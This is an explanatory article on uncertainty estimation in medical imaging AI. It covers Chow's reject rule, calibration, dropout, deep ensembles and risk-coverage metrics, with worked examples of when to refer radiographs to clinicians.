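# Uncertainty estimation and deferral of uncertain cases to clinicians in medical AI

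## Uncertain predictions and the choice to hand a case to a clinician

Uncertainty estimation in medical AI gives each prediction an *uncertainty score*, a number that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong. The predictions are usually narrow, such as whether a chest radiograph shows fluid around the lung or whether a mole is cancerous. A hospital can use the score to decide which cases to leave to the software and which to hand to a clinician. Handing a case to a clinician is called *deferral*. In *selective prediction*, the model answers some cases and abstains on the rest, and the share it answers is its *coverage*.

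Doctors already refer uncertain cases to each other. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) compares an abstaining classifier to a general practitioner faced with unusual symptoms, who can commit to a diagnosis that may be badly wrong or refer the patient to a specialist, which takes time and money. Software needs an explicit rule for making that choice and a number to use as the rule's input.

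### One radiograph, from score to decision

Suppose an emergency department takes a chest radiograph of a breathless patient. At the hospital in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, a product named hChestXR automatically processes each image and scores it from 1 to 100 for each of eight findings, including pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The manufacturer has fixed the threshold at 50, and any score above that counts as positive. If the patient's image scores 46 for pneumothorax, the output is negative, just as it would be for a score of 3. The investigators could not retrieve scores of 50 or below, so they could not identify near misses either.

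A deferral system adds a check between the score and the report. It might send a radiologist every image that scores between 20 and 80. The radiologist would then read an image that scores 46 but not one that scores 3.

Two rates describe how well the thresholded output performs: *sensitivity*, the share of diseased cases labeled positive, and *specificity*, the share of healthy cases labeled negative. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, the software flagged 62 of 64 abnormal chest radiographs (a sensitivity of about 97%) and correctly classified 346 of 458 normal ones as normal (a specificity of about 76%), with some of the false alarms caused by nipple shadows.

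Neither rate gives the chance that a particular result is right. That software classified 174 images as abnormal, and only 62 of them were. Of the 348 it classified as normal, two were abnormal, so a negative result was far more likely to be right than a positive one. These chances depend on how common disease is, and *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share of chest radiographs with disease at 1% to 20%. At 1%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, roughly one in 26 positive results would be correct.

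Changing the threshold for a diagnosis trades missed cases against false positives. In *Artifact-Controlled Multi-Vertebral Transfer Learning Ensemble for Patient-Level Three-Class Osteoporosis Screening*, the model missed 14 of 43 patients with osteoporosis when the most probable of three diagnoses was used. Lowering the probability needed for an osteoporosis diagnosis to 0.26 reduced the missed cases to 10 but raised false positives from 12 to 21. The best threshold can also differ between datasets. For the tuberculosis software in *Validating the effectiveness of an AI algorithm for pulmonary tuberculosis screening*, it was 0.085, compared with 0.350 in earlier testing.

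A model's score is more useful when it can be read as a probability. A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if it gives a set of radiographs an 80% chance of pneumothorax, 80% of them show one. A score of 80 out of 100 cannot be read this way until someone has compared scores with outcomes. Calibration is also not enough by itself. If 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish patients who have the disease from those who do not.

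### Low risk is not the same as low uncertainty

An uncertainty score describes the prediction rather than the patient, so two patients with similar risk scores can have very different uncertainty scores. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, give the example of two patients whose estimated risks of heart disease were 55% and 65%. They trained a simple statistical model on each of 1,000 random resamples of a public heart-disease dataset and measured how much each patient's predicted risk varied. The standard deviation was 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other. The prediction with the larger spread depends much more on which records happened to be in the training data, and the paper suggests collecting more information on that patient before making any decision.

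Many practical systems have only a risk score. They place two thresholds on it, report "normal" below the lower one and "abnormal" above the upper one, and treat distance from the thresholds as confidence. This works for cases that resemble the training data. It can fail on a patient with situs inversus, whose organs are mirrored, if the model gives the image a 2% risk merely because it has no experience of such anatomy. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains that most ordinary classifiers learn the boundary between diagnoses but not which inputs are common. Their scores can therefore support *ambiguity rejection*, which catches cases where the diagnoses overlap or the model is too simple for the true pattern, but not *novelty rejection*, which catches cases unlike anything in training. Software that reports normal images with no human reading,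 as proposed in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, would need its low risk scores to be trustworthy.

Researchers often sort uncertainty by its source. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from the case itself, and more training data would not remove it. For example, if a patient moves during an X-ray exposure, a faint shadow at the base of the lung may be fluid or blur. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more or better data could reduce it. *Understanding and leveraging uncertainties in autosegmentation for radiotherapy* gives rare pathologies as the typical example.

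What a referral can achieve depends on whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. By the strict definition in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a human cannot predict any better than the model when the uncertainty is purely aleatoric, so referring a blurred image to a radiologist doesn't help if the radiologist sees only that image. But *JUCAL* (2026) points out that this "irreducible" part can shrink if someone measures something new, and a radiologist can ask for a second view, a CT scan or last year's radiograph. A human reader has the clearest advantage when the uncertainty is epistemic, provided that the reader has seen the rare condition before.

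The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. Khan, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large-Scale Public Data*, trained a chest radiograph model on growing amounts of data. Their epistemic measure, the variance between repeated, slightly altered runs of the network, generally fell or held steady. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), it fell from 0.0007 to 0.0004. Their measure of total uncertainty did not follow this pattern. For tuberculosis, it fell from 0.19 to 0.08, rose to 0.35, then fell to 0.22.

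Researchers disagree about how to define aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025) considers a model for which only two explanations remain plausible, and these predict opposite answers with full certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here if it means disagreement between plausible explanations, but close to zero if it means the number of explanations that remain. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two terms cannot cover all the quantities researchers have used them to describe. The distinction is still useful as a rough guide to remedies, but when a system reports separate "aleatoric" and "epistemic" numbers, those numbers depend on the particular formulas it uses.

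### Displaying, withholding and routing

Once a system has an uncertainty score, it can put it to three uses, which change the clinician's work in different ways.

The mildest way to use an uncertainty estimate is to display it. In *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, software divided a night's sleep into stages and highlighted the stretches where its probabilities were most spread out across the stages, so that an expert could review those first. The software still showed its predictions for the highlighted stretches.

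A system can also withhold the prediction. *Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI* rejected every prediction with a confidence below 0.8, which removed 442 of 2,303 images (19.2%).

Routing uses the uncertainty estimate to decide whether the model or a clinician handles each case. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* proposes that the model keep the cases it is most confident about and that experts review the rest. In one test on gastrointestinal images, the model's accuracy was 68.3% on all cases and 85.2% on the quarter it was most confident about. But accuracy on the retained cases can hide missed abnormalities. Most of the gain in this test came from healthy cases, and sensitivity in the confident quarter was only 61.1%, so the model missed nearly four in ten of the abnormalities there. Under the proposed plan,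 no expert would review those images.

### Chow's rule

The standard answer to when to abstain comes from C. K. Chow. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to a 1957 paper on character recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out the general relation between errors and rejections.

Let a correct answer cost 0, an error cost 1 and a rejection cost *c*. For an image *x*, the model assigns a probability *p*(*y* | *x*) to each possible diagnosis *y*. If it gives the most probable diagnosis, its chance of error, and so its expected cost, is 1 − max *p*(*y* | *x*). A rejection costs *c* whatever the truth turns out to be. The model should therefore answer when

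1 − max *p*(*y* | *x*) < *c*

and reject otherwise. With two possible answers this becomes a pair of thresholds on one probability, as Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, set out: report disease above 1 − *c*, report no disease below *c*, and reject in between. The cost *c* has to be below 0.5, because the more probable of two answers is never wrong more than half the time.

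Suppose a referral is a tenth as bad as an error, so *c* = 0.1. The model should then answer only when its chance of error is below 10%, which means a disease probability under 10% or over 90%. If the breathless patient's score of 46 were a calibrated 46% probability, a "negative" report would have an expected loss of 0.46, compared with 0.1 for a referral, so the image would go to the radiologist. An image with a 3% probability of disease would stay with the software.

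The same arithmetic works for a whole day's list. Take 1,000 invented radiographs in three groups, with all costs in units of one error:

| Group | Radiographs | Model's chance of error | Cost if the model answers | Cost if it refers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 2% | 12 | 60 |
| Fairly clear | 250 | 8% | 20 | 25 |
| Doubtful | 150 | 30% | 45 | 15 |

The total is 77 if the model answers every case and 100 if it refers every case. Chow's rule refers only the doubtful group, which brings the total down to 47. Referring the fairly clear group as well would prevent 20 errors, but the extra referrals would count for 25.

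Any confidence threshold implies a value of *c*, even if no one chose the threshold with *c* in mind. If the confidence score is a true probability, the prostate study's threshold of 0.8 means that a referral counts as one fifth as bad as an error. The investigators chose 0.8 through repeated experiments and didn't state how they weighed referrals against errors. The osteoporosis study also tried abstention, with a threshold of 0.64, which corresponds to a *c* of 0.36. The model abstained on 53 of 190 patients, and about one in five of its remaining answers was wrong.

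### What the rule leaves out

Chow's simplest version treats all errors alike. In medicine, a missed pneumothorax and a false alarm have very different consequences, and Khan and colleagues set their thresholds to favour sensitivity for that reason. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, allow for unequal errors by rejecting a case when the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds the loss from rejecting. Suppose that a referral has a loss of 1, a false alarm 10 and a missed disease 50. The model should then report "normal" only when the probability of disease is below 2%, while the threshold for reporting disease stays at 90%. An image with a 5% probability of disease, which the equal-loss rule would have passed as normal, now goes to a radiologist. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* concludes more generally that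 people who face different losses should not necessarily use the same measure of uncertainty.

The rule also assigns a fixed loss to each referral without accounting for clinicians' errors. *A Systematic Review*, on AI and lung nodules in chest X-rays, lists a 2021 reader study by Yoo and colleagues in which radiologists had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 79%, while trainees had 61% and 88%. If radiologists misread a quarter of the 150 doubtful radiographs in the earlier example, referring them would result in a total loss of 52.5 (15 for the radiologists' time and 37.5 for their errors), compared with 45 for the model alone. Referral reduces the total loss only when the clinician's error rate on those particular cases is lower than the model's by more than the loss assigned to a referral. *Learned deferral* aims to estimate that difference case by case by training the routing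 rule on past decisions of both the model and clinicians.

A fixed *c* assumes that the hundredth referral of the day is no more of a burden than the first. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* puts the shortfall of radiologists in the UK at 30%, with about 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. A department in that position can do only a fixed number of readings. It may also struggle to set *c*, since minutes of a radiologist's time and missed cancers have no common unit. Franc and colleagues avoid both problems by fixing the coverage and minimising the error rate among the answered cases (the *selective risk*). They prove that the best strategy is still to rank the cases by the expected loss from answering and refer those above a cut-off. A risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk at every possible cut-off. If radiologists can read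 only 100 of the 1,000 radiographs above, 50 doubtful ones stay with the software, and about 15 of those answers will be wrong.

All of this assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. If a model reports 95% confidence in cases where it is right only 85% of the time, then at *c* = 0.1 it will keep those cases when it should hand them over. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Hendrickx and colleagues prefer to derive the thresholds from measured rates of true and false positives.

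### The medical case for abstention

The theory of abstention was decades old before it drew much attention in medical AI. Much of the medical work on it starts from Kompa and colleagues' argument that medical machine learning should be able to say "I don't know". They observed that four of the most widely cited medical models since 2016, for diabetic eye disease, skin cancer, pneumonia and tuberculosis, had no way to abstain. In their view, software should prompt clinicians to seek a second opinion, as a physician does when asking a colleague about a puzzling case. Staff could order another laboratory test for a patient with an uncertain prediction, or look first at the patients whom the model confidently predicts are in danger. Their abstention loss is Chow's, which assigns 0 to a correct answer, 1 to an error and a value in between to abstaining. They suggested that the clinician could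 still see the model's output when it abstains.

They also expected uncertainty scores to serve as a safeguard. They argued that a good model should report high uncertainty for a patient unlike those in its training data, for measurements outside the usual range at a new hospital, and even for an image that an attacker has altered. The paper does not demonstrate that existing methods meet these requirements. Its only patient-level analysis is the heart-disease example, and it did not test whether physicians make better decisions after a model abstains.

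*Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology*, published in February 2026, repeats the call and finds that most current models still lack the ability. The work began when radiologists at the investigators' hospital asked how sure they could be of a model's prediction for the next patient. The model was for rare tumours of the thymus and was built on ten years of scans, and the radiologists had no prospect of more data.

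## How a model measures its own uncertainty

An image classifier outputs a probability for each possible diagnosis, and the simplest uncertainty scores are calculated directly from those probabilities. Other methods collect several predictions for the same image and measure how much they vary. They get these predictions by altering the image, altering the network or training more than one network.

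### Scores from a single prediction

The last layer of a neural network produces one raw number for each diagnosis, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If a radiograph gets a logit of 2 for "pneumothorax" and 0 for "no pneumothorax", the softmax probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The *maximum softmax probability* is the larger of the two, and the uncertainty score is one minus it, here 0.12. Chow's rule compares this score with the penalty set for a referral. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, rescaled the score for their two-class glaucoma model to run from 0 (certain) to 1 (a probability of 0.5 for each class).

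*Predictive entropy* uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest:

*H*(*p*) = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

Entropy is 0 bits when one diagnosis has all the probability and 1 bit when two diagnoses have half each. Entropy and the maximum softmax probability rank cases in the same order when there are only two possible diagnoses, but they can rank them differently when there are three. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.97 bits, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.37 bits, although the maximum probability is 0.6 in both.

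Either score needs only one run of the network (a *forward pass*) and no retraining. But training produces a single set of weights, and the softmax output doesn't account for other weights that would have fitted the training data about as well. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) illustrated this in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* with a small network that separated two groups of points on a plane. Its softmax output was close to 0 or 1 everywhere except in a narrow strip along the boundary, even in places where a different but equally plausible boundary would have reversed the classification.

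### Temperature scaling

Developers can correct overconfident probabilities with *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by one number *T* before the softmax. They choose the *T* that best fits labelled cases held back from training. A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.

The model in the earlier example reports 95% confidence but is right only 85% of the time. A *T* of about 1.7 lowers that confidence to 85%, and Chow's rule with *c* = 0.1 then refers those cases.

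Dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which diagnosis ranks highest, so accuracy stays the same. With two diagnoses, the ranking of cases by uncertainty stays the same too. A department that refers its 100 most uncertain images each day would therefore refer the same 100 after scaling. Referrals would change only in a department that uses a fixed probability threshold. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes the method as a strong baseline that needs almost no extra computation, but warns that it corrects calibration only for data like the held-back set. After a dataset shift, the model can still be confident in wrong diagnoses.

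### Altering the image

*Test-time augmentation* measures how much a prediction changes when the image is altered slightly. The software makes randomly altered copies, for example by rotating or brightening the image, and runs the network on each one. The average of the resulting probabilities is the prediction, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty score. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for retinal disease screening, used 20 copies per image, which requires 20 forward passes instead of one. However, the method works with an already trained network.

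The developer has to choose alterations that don't change the correct diagnosis. Mirroring a photograph of a mole is harmless, but mirroring a chest radiograph puts the heart on the wrong side, so some of the variation in the predictions would come from the alteration rather than from uncertainty about the diagnosis. The method also misses consistent errors. A network that misidentifies a skin fold as the edge of a collapsed lung may do so in all 20 copies.

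### Monte Carlo dropout

*Dropout* began as a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's internal units at each step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Normally, all the units are on when the network is in use. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that leaving dropout on during use gives an approximate Bayesian estimate of how much the prediction would vary across all the sets of weights that are plausible given the training data.

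*Monte Carlo dropout* runs one image through the network several times, with a different random selection of units switched off each time. The mean of the resulting probabilities is the prediction, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty score. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) used 15 passes per slide, with a 25% chance of switching off each unit, while *Beyond Accuracy* used 50 passes. More passes give more stable estimates. If the probabilities for an image have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of 10 passes typically has an error of about 0.06, and the mean of 100 passes about 0.02.

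Estimating uncertainty with dropout requires no extra training if the network already has dropout layers. But the networks sampled by dropping units are all variants of one trained network, and their predictions tend to be similar. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that dropout usually understates epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data. Another problem is that the dropout rate affects both training and the size of the uncertainty scores, so a developer who raises it to improve training will also change every score.

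Deferring the cases with the highest uncertainty scores can even lower accuracy on the rest. This happened when Wundram and Baumgartner used dropout to score uncertainty on glaucoma images. They applied dropout at only one point near the end of the network and used 10 passes, so the result may not hold for dropout applied throughout a network.

### Deep ensembles

A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks with the same design, each trained from scratch on the same data. The networks start with different random weights and process the training images in different orders, so they reach different solutions. The ensemble's prediction for a new image is the average of its members' predictions, and the disagreement between them is a measure of uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, though their advantage narrows once developers calibrate the individual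 networks.

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and five times as much storage. Five is a common choice, and each additional network improves the ensemble less. Developers often share most of the network between members, which takes much less computation and storage. *Beyond Accuracy* kept one pretrained feature extractor fixed and trained five small classifiers on top of it, and *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* did the same with a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many tissue images. But if the shared part discards a faint sign of disease, none of the five classifiers can recover it.

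A standard deep ensemble also measures a narrower kind of uncertainty than Kompa and colleagues did when they resampled their heart-disease records. Its members all train on the same data, so their disagreement reflects only the randomness of training.

Researchers disagree about how much variation ensembles leave out. In experiments on several tasks, *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that training randomness contributed more variation than the choice of data. In *Position*, a ten-member ensemble underestimated the variation found across 200 networks trained on 20 different simulated datasets. These results are compatible, since ensembles may capture most of the variation and still underestimate the total.

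### Uncertainty from one pass

Running a network many times can take too much time or computing power, so some methods train a single network to output its uncertainty directly. An *evidential network* outputs an amount of "evidence" for each diagnosis instead of a probability. In the standard version, the software adds 1 to each amount and divides by the new total to get probabilities. Evidence of 8 for disease and 0 against gives a 90% probability of disease, and so does evidence of 89 for and 9 against. The total evidence is much larger in the second case, which the method counts as lower epistemic uncertainty.

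Evidential methods need only one forward pass, but the network must be trained with a special objective that includes a penalty for assigning too much evidence. The strength of that penalty largely determines the size of the uncertainty scores, so *Position* treats the scores as meaningful only relative to each other. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the epistemic uncertainty these methods report often doesn't decrease with more data. Other single-pass methods measure how far an image lies from the training data.

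### Splitting the entropy in two

An ensemble's average prediction hides whether the members agree. To recover that information, researchers commonly split the entropy of the average into two parts. If *p*ₘ is the prediction of member *m*, *M* is the number of members and *p̄* is their average, then

*H*(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σₘ *H*(*p*ₘ) + *I*

The average entropy of the members is high when each member spreads its probability over several diagnoses, and researchers usually interpret it as aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, *I*, is the *mutual information* between the diagnosis and the choice of member. It is high when each member gives one diagnosis a high probability but that diagnosis differs between members, and researchers usually interpret it as epistemic uncertainty. The same formula works for dropout, with passes in place of members.

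Here are three invented ensembles of five members. All three have an average disease probability of 0.5.

| Ensemble | Members' probabilities of disease | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Split | 0.02, 0.98, 0.02, 0.98, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Scattered | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

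In the split ensemble, each member at 0.02 or 0.98 has an entropy of 0.14 bits, and the member at 0.5 has 1 bit. The average is (4 × 0.14 + 1) / 5 = 0.31 bits. Subtracting this from the 1 bit of entropy in the ensemble's averaged prediction gives 0.69 bits of mutual information. The undecided ensemble's uncertainty is usually attributed to an ambiguous image, and the split ensemble's to training that did not determine how to classify the case.

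### Why the split is disputed

Mutual information may not be a good measure of epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that such a measure should reach its maximum when a model knows nothing. They represent complete ignorance as an even spread of belief over every probability from 0 to 1. Mutual information is then only about 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit when half the belief is on a probability of 0 and half on 1. The scattered ensemble shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Its members agree on very little, yet the formula labels most of the uncertainty as aleatoric. Someone who defines epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between explanations could accept that result.

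Another alternative splits the variance of the prediction instead of its entropy. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) prefers this version, arguing that it avoids such inconsistencies. Here, though, it puts the ensembles in the same order, with a variance between members of 0 for the undecided ensemble, 0.18 for the split one and 0.08 for the scattered one.

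The "aleatoric" part is the average entropy of the members' predictions, so it is wrong if those predictions are wrong about how ambiguous an image is. *Position* showed a similar problem for numerical predictions, using simulated data with a region that had almost no noise but a hard-to-learn pattern. The ensemble failed to learn the pattern, counted its own errors as noise in the data, and gave a low epistemic score. A clinic that relied on these scores would keep ordering new images when the fault was in the model.

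The two parts also tend to rise and fall together. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the entropy split to 12 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means both rank the images identically. Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. But they estimated, for a related formula, that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45. They found no method that separated the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

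A hospital may not need to separate the two kinds of uncertainty if it only wants to decide whether the model should answer. *Position* notes that selective prediction benefits from total uncertainty, since either kind can make a prediction wrong. The distinction matters more when staff are choosing between repeating a scan and collecting more training data.

### When every member is wrong

Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal an error only if some members don't make it. If most of the training radiographs with a pneumothorax also show a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it, five networks may all learn to rely on the drain. For a patient whose lung has fully re-expanded but whose drain is still in place, all five might assign a 98% probability to pneumothorax. The mutual information would be zero and the total entropy only 0.14 bits, so a deferral system would not send the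 case to a clinician.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give an exact account of what an ensemble misses. They measure a prediction's loss as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct answer. Some loss is unavoidable because the data are noisy. The rest of an average member's loss splits into two parts:

average member loss − unavoidable loss = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − unavoidable loss)

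The first bracket is the loss that averaging removes. It depends on differences between the members and is called the "visible" part. The second bracket is the loss that remains after averaging, including loss from errors that all members share, and disagreement between members does not reveal it. For the patient with the drain, each member has a loss of 5.6 bits and so does the ensemble, so the visible part is zero.

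They also found that language models disagreed less when they shared more of their training before branching apart. If the same holds for images, five classifiers on one pretrained network will miss more uncertainty than five separately trained networks. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) found that measured epistemic uncertainty can also collapse in wider networks, possibly because one large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones.

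Models trained on the same data can still disagree. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025), an ensemble learned to classify digits from data with a perfect shortcut, and its members were fully confident but contradicted each other on nearly all test images. In medicine, however, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that three-model ensembles were unanimous in many of their high-risk errors. *Position* recommends treating any epistemic score as a lower bound and checking separately for systematic errors, using held-back data or expert knowledge. A high score is a reason to review a prediction, which may be unsafe even when the score is low.

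### The retinal study of 2017

Leibig and colleagues brought these methods to medical imaging at scale, using Monte Carlo dropout to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They used images from a public competition on the website Kaggle, with 35,126 for training and 53,576 for testing, which clinicians had graded in five stages. About 73% of the images showed no disease. They also tested on Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 images.

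One network detected any retinopathy, and another detected disease beyond the mild stage. In both, dropout after every convolutional layer (the layers that pick out visual patterns) gave each unit a 20% chance of being switched off. The software ran each image through the network 100 times, which took less than 200 milliseconds on the graphics cards of the time. An image with a mean probability of disease of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14 was correctly labelled healthy. Another, with a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27, was wrongly labelled diseased.

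The investigators then removed the images with the largest standard deviations, as if referring them to a doctor, and scored the network on the rest. For any retinopathy on the Kaggle images, removing the most uncertain 20% raised accuracy from about 87% to at least 90%. Removing a random 20% made no difference. They also reported the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one:

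| Test images | Disease to detect | AUC, none referred | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Any | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle | Beyond mild | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor | Any | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor | Beyond mild | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

Some of the referrals resembled choices a doctor might make. When the investigators referred every image with a standard deviation above 0.2, nearly 20% of the referred images came from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, compared with about 8% of the other images. The network had classified each eye separately, without the other eye's label.

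The paper concluded that ordinary softmax confidence was not good enough. When the task was to detect any retinopathy in the Kaggle images, referring up to about 30% of cases by softmax confidence did worse than referring cases at random. But softmax confidence was a usable guide for another network, built by a competition entrant. The entropy of the averaged dropout predictions also worked about as well as their standard deviation. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from averaging the 100 predictions rather than from measuring their spread.

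No clinician reread the referred images. The gains were measured only on the easier images that the network kept, so they do not show how accurate a clinic would be if doctors handled the rest.

Deep ensembles have replaced dropout as the usual baseline, and are now commonly built by putting several small classifiers on top of a large pretrained network. *Beyond Accuracy*, a current benchmark, compares softmax confidence, entropy, dropout, test-time augmentation and an ensemble on retinal images. Dropout is still used, largely because it needs only one trained network. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) applied it to a chest radiograph classifier trained on 137,593 images.

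## Risk-coverage curves and other ways to score a system that can abstain

Leibig and colleagues scored their retinal network at four referral rates between 0% and 30%. A *risk-coverage curve* scores a model at every possible referral rate. To draw one, investigators run the model on labelled cases it did not see in training and sort its predictions from most to least confident. They accept the most confident prediction and record the error rate, then add one prediction at a time, recalculating the error rate among those accepted, until they have accepted them all. The curve plots this error rate (selective risk) against the share of cases accepted (coverage).

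With a useful confidence score, the curve starts low and climbs towards the model's overall error rate. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots one for a network that sorted 10,000 everyday photographs into 100 categories. The network was wrong on 29% of all the photographs, but on only about 6% of the half it was most confident about. When scores are tied, the order of the files could change the curve, so *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages over all possible orders.

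Curves from two systems often cross, so investigators usually reduce each curve to a single number. Their choice of number can change which system looks better.

### AURC, AUGRC and excess AURC

Suppose a model reads ten radiographs, and its sixth and tenth most confident predictions are wrong.

| Rank by confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
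| 1 to 5 | Right | 10% to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Wrong | 60% | 1/6 = 0.167 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| 7 | Right | 70% | 1/7 = 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | Right | 80% | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 9 | Right | 90% | 1/9 = 0.111 | 0.1 |
| 10 | Wrong | 100% | 2/10 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average over ten levels | | | 0.075 | 0.06 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk, here about 0.075. The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the average *generalized risk*, here 0.06. Lower is better for both.

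Selective risk divides the errors among accepted cases by the number of accepted cases, while generalized risk divides the same errors by all ten cases. Selective risk is therefore the chance of error for a patient whose image the model has accepted, and generalized risk is the chance that the next patient gets a wrong answer that nobody reviews.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) proposed AUGRC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* because they found AURC gives too much weight to a few confident errors. In the ten-case example, the error at rank 6 adds 0.065 to AURC and 0.05 to AUGRC. An error at rank 1 would add 0.293 to AURC but only 0.1 to AUGRC. AURC's imbalance grows with the number of cases. Among 1,000 cases, an error on the most confident case adds nearly 11 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking, but only twice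 as much to AUGRC.

This weighting can put the worse model ahead. Suppose model A is wrong at ranks 1 and 10, and model B at ranks 4, 5 and 6. Model B makes more errors and ranks them less well, but its AURC is better, at 0.26 compared with 0.30 for model A. AUGRC puts model A ahead, with 0.11 compared with 0.18 for model B. Traub and colleagues found a similar reversal between two methods on real photographs, where the confident errors involved were on ambiguous or mislabelled images. In their benchmark of 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets. A hospital may well want confident errors to count for more, since it could catch them only by referring nearly every case. AUGRC also gives them more weight, but in proportion to the number of coverage levels at which the model would have accepted them.

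Even a perfect confidence score cannot bring AURC to zero if the model makes mistakes. In the example, AURC would still be 0.031 if the two errors were the two least confident predictions. Geifman and colleagues subtract this minimum to get the *excess AURC*, here 0.043, so that they can compare confidence scores across easy and hard problems.

The subtraction doesn't fully remove the effect of the model's error rate. On a large dataset, a random confidence score has an excess AURC of about 0.18 if the model is wrong 20% of the time and 0.05 if it is wrong 5% of the time, though it is equally useless in both cases. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) therefore divides the excess AURC by that of a random score, so that 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 a random one. The ten cases score about 0.26 on this scale. Traub and colleagues object that this version still gives too much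 weight to confident errors.

All of these areas average over coverage levels that a hospital might never use, and they usually count every error equally. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that AURC and excess AURC cannot distinguish two systems whose errors fall at the same ranks, even if one system's confident errors are much more harmful. In the example, AURC is 0.075 whether the error at rank 6 is a missed pneumothorax or a false alarm. Generalized risk can use unequal losses. With a loss of 50 for a missed disease and 10 for a false alarm, its average over coverage levels is 2.6 when the missed disease is at rank 6 and the false alarm at rank 10, and 1.0 when the two errors swap ranks.

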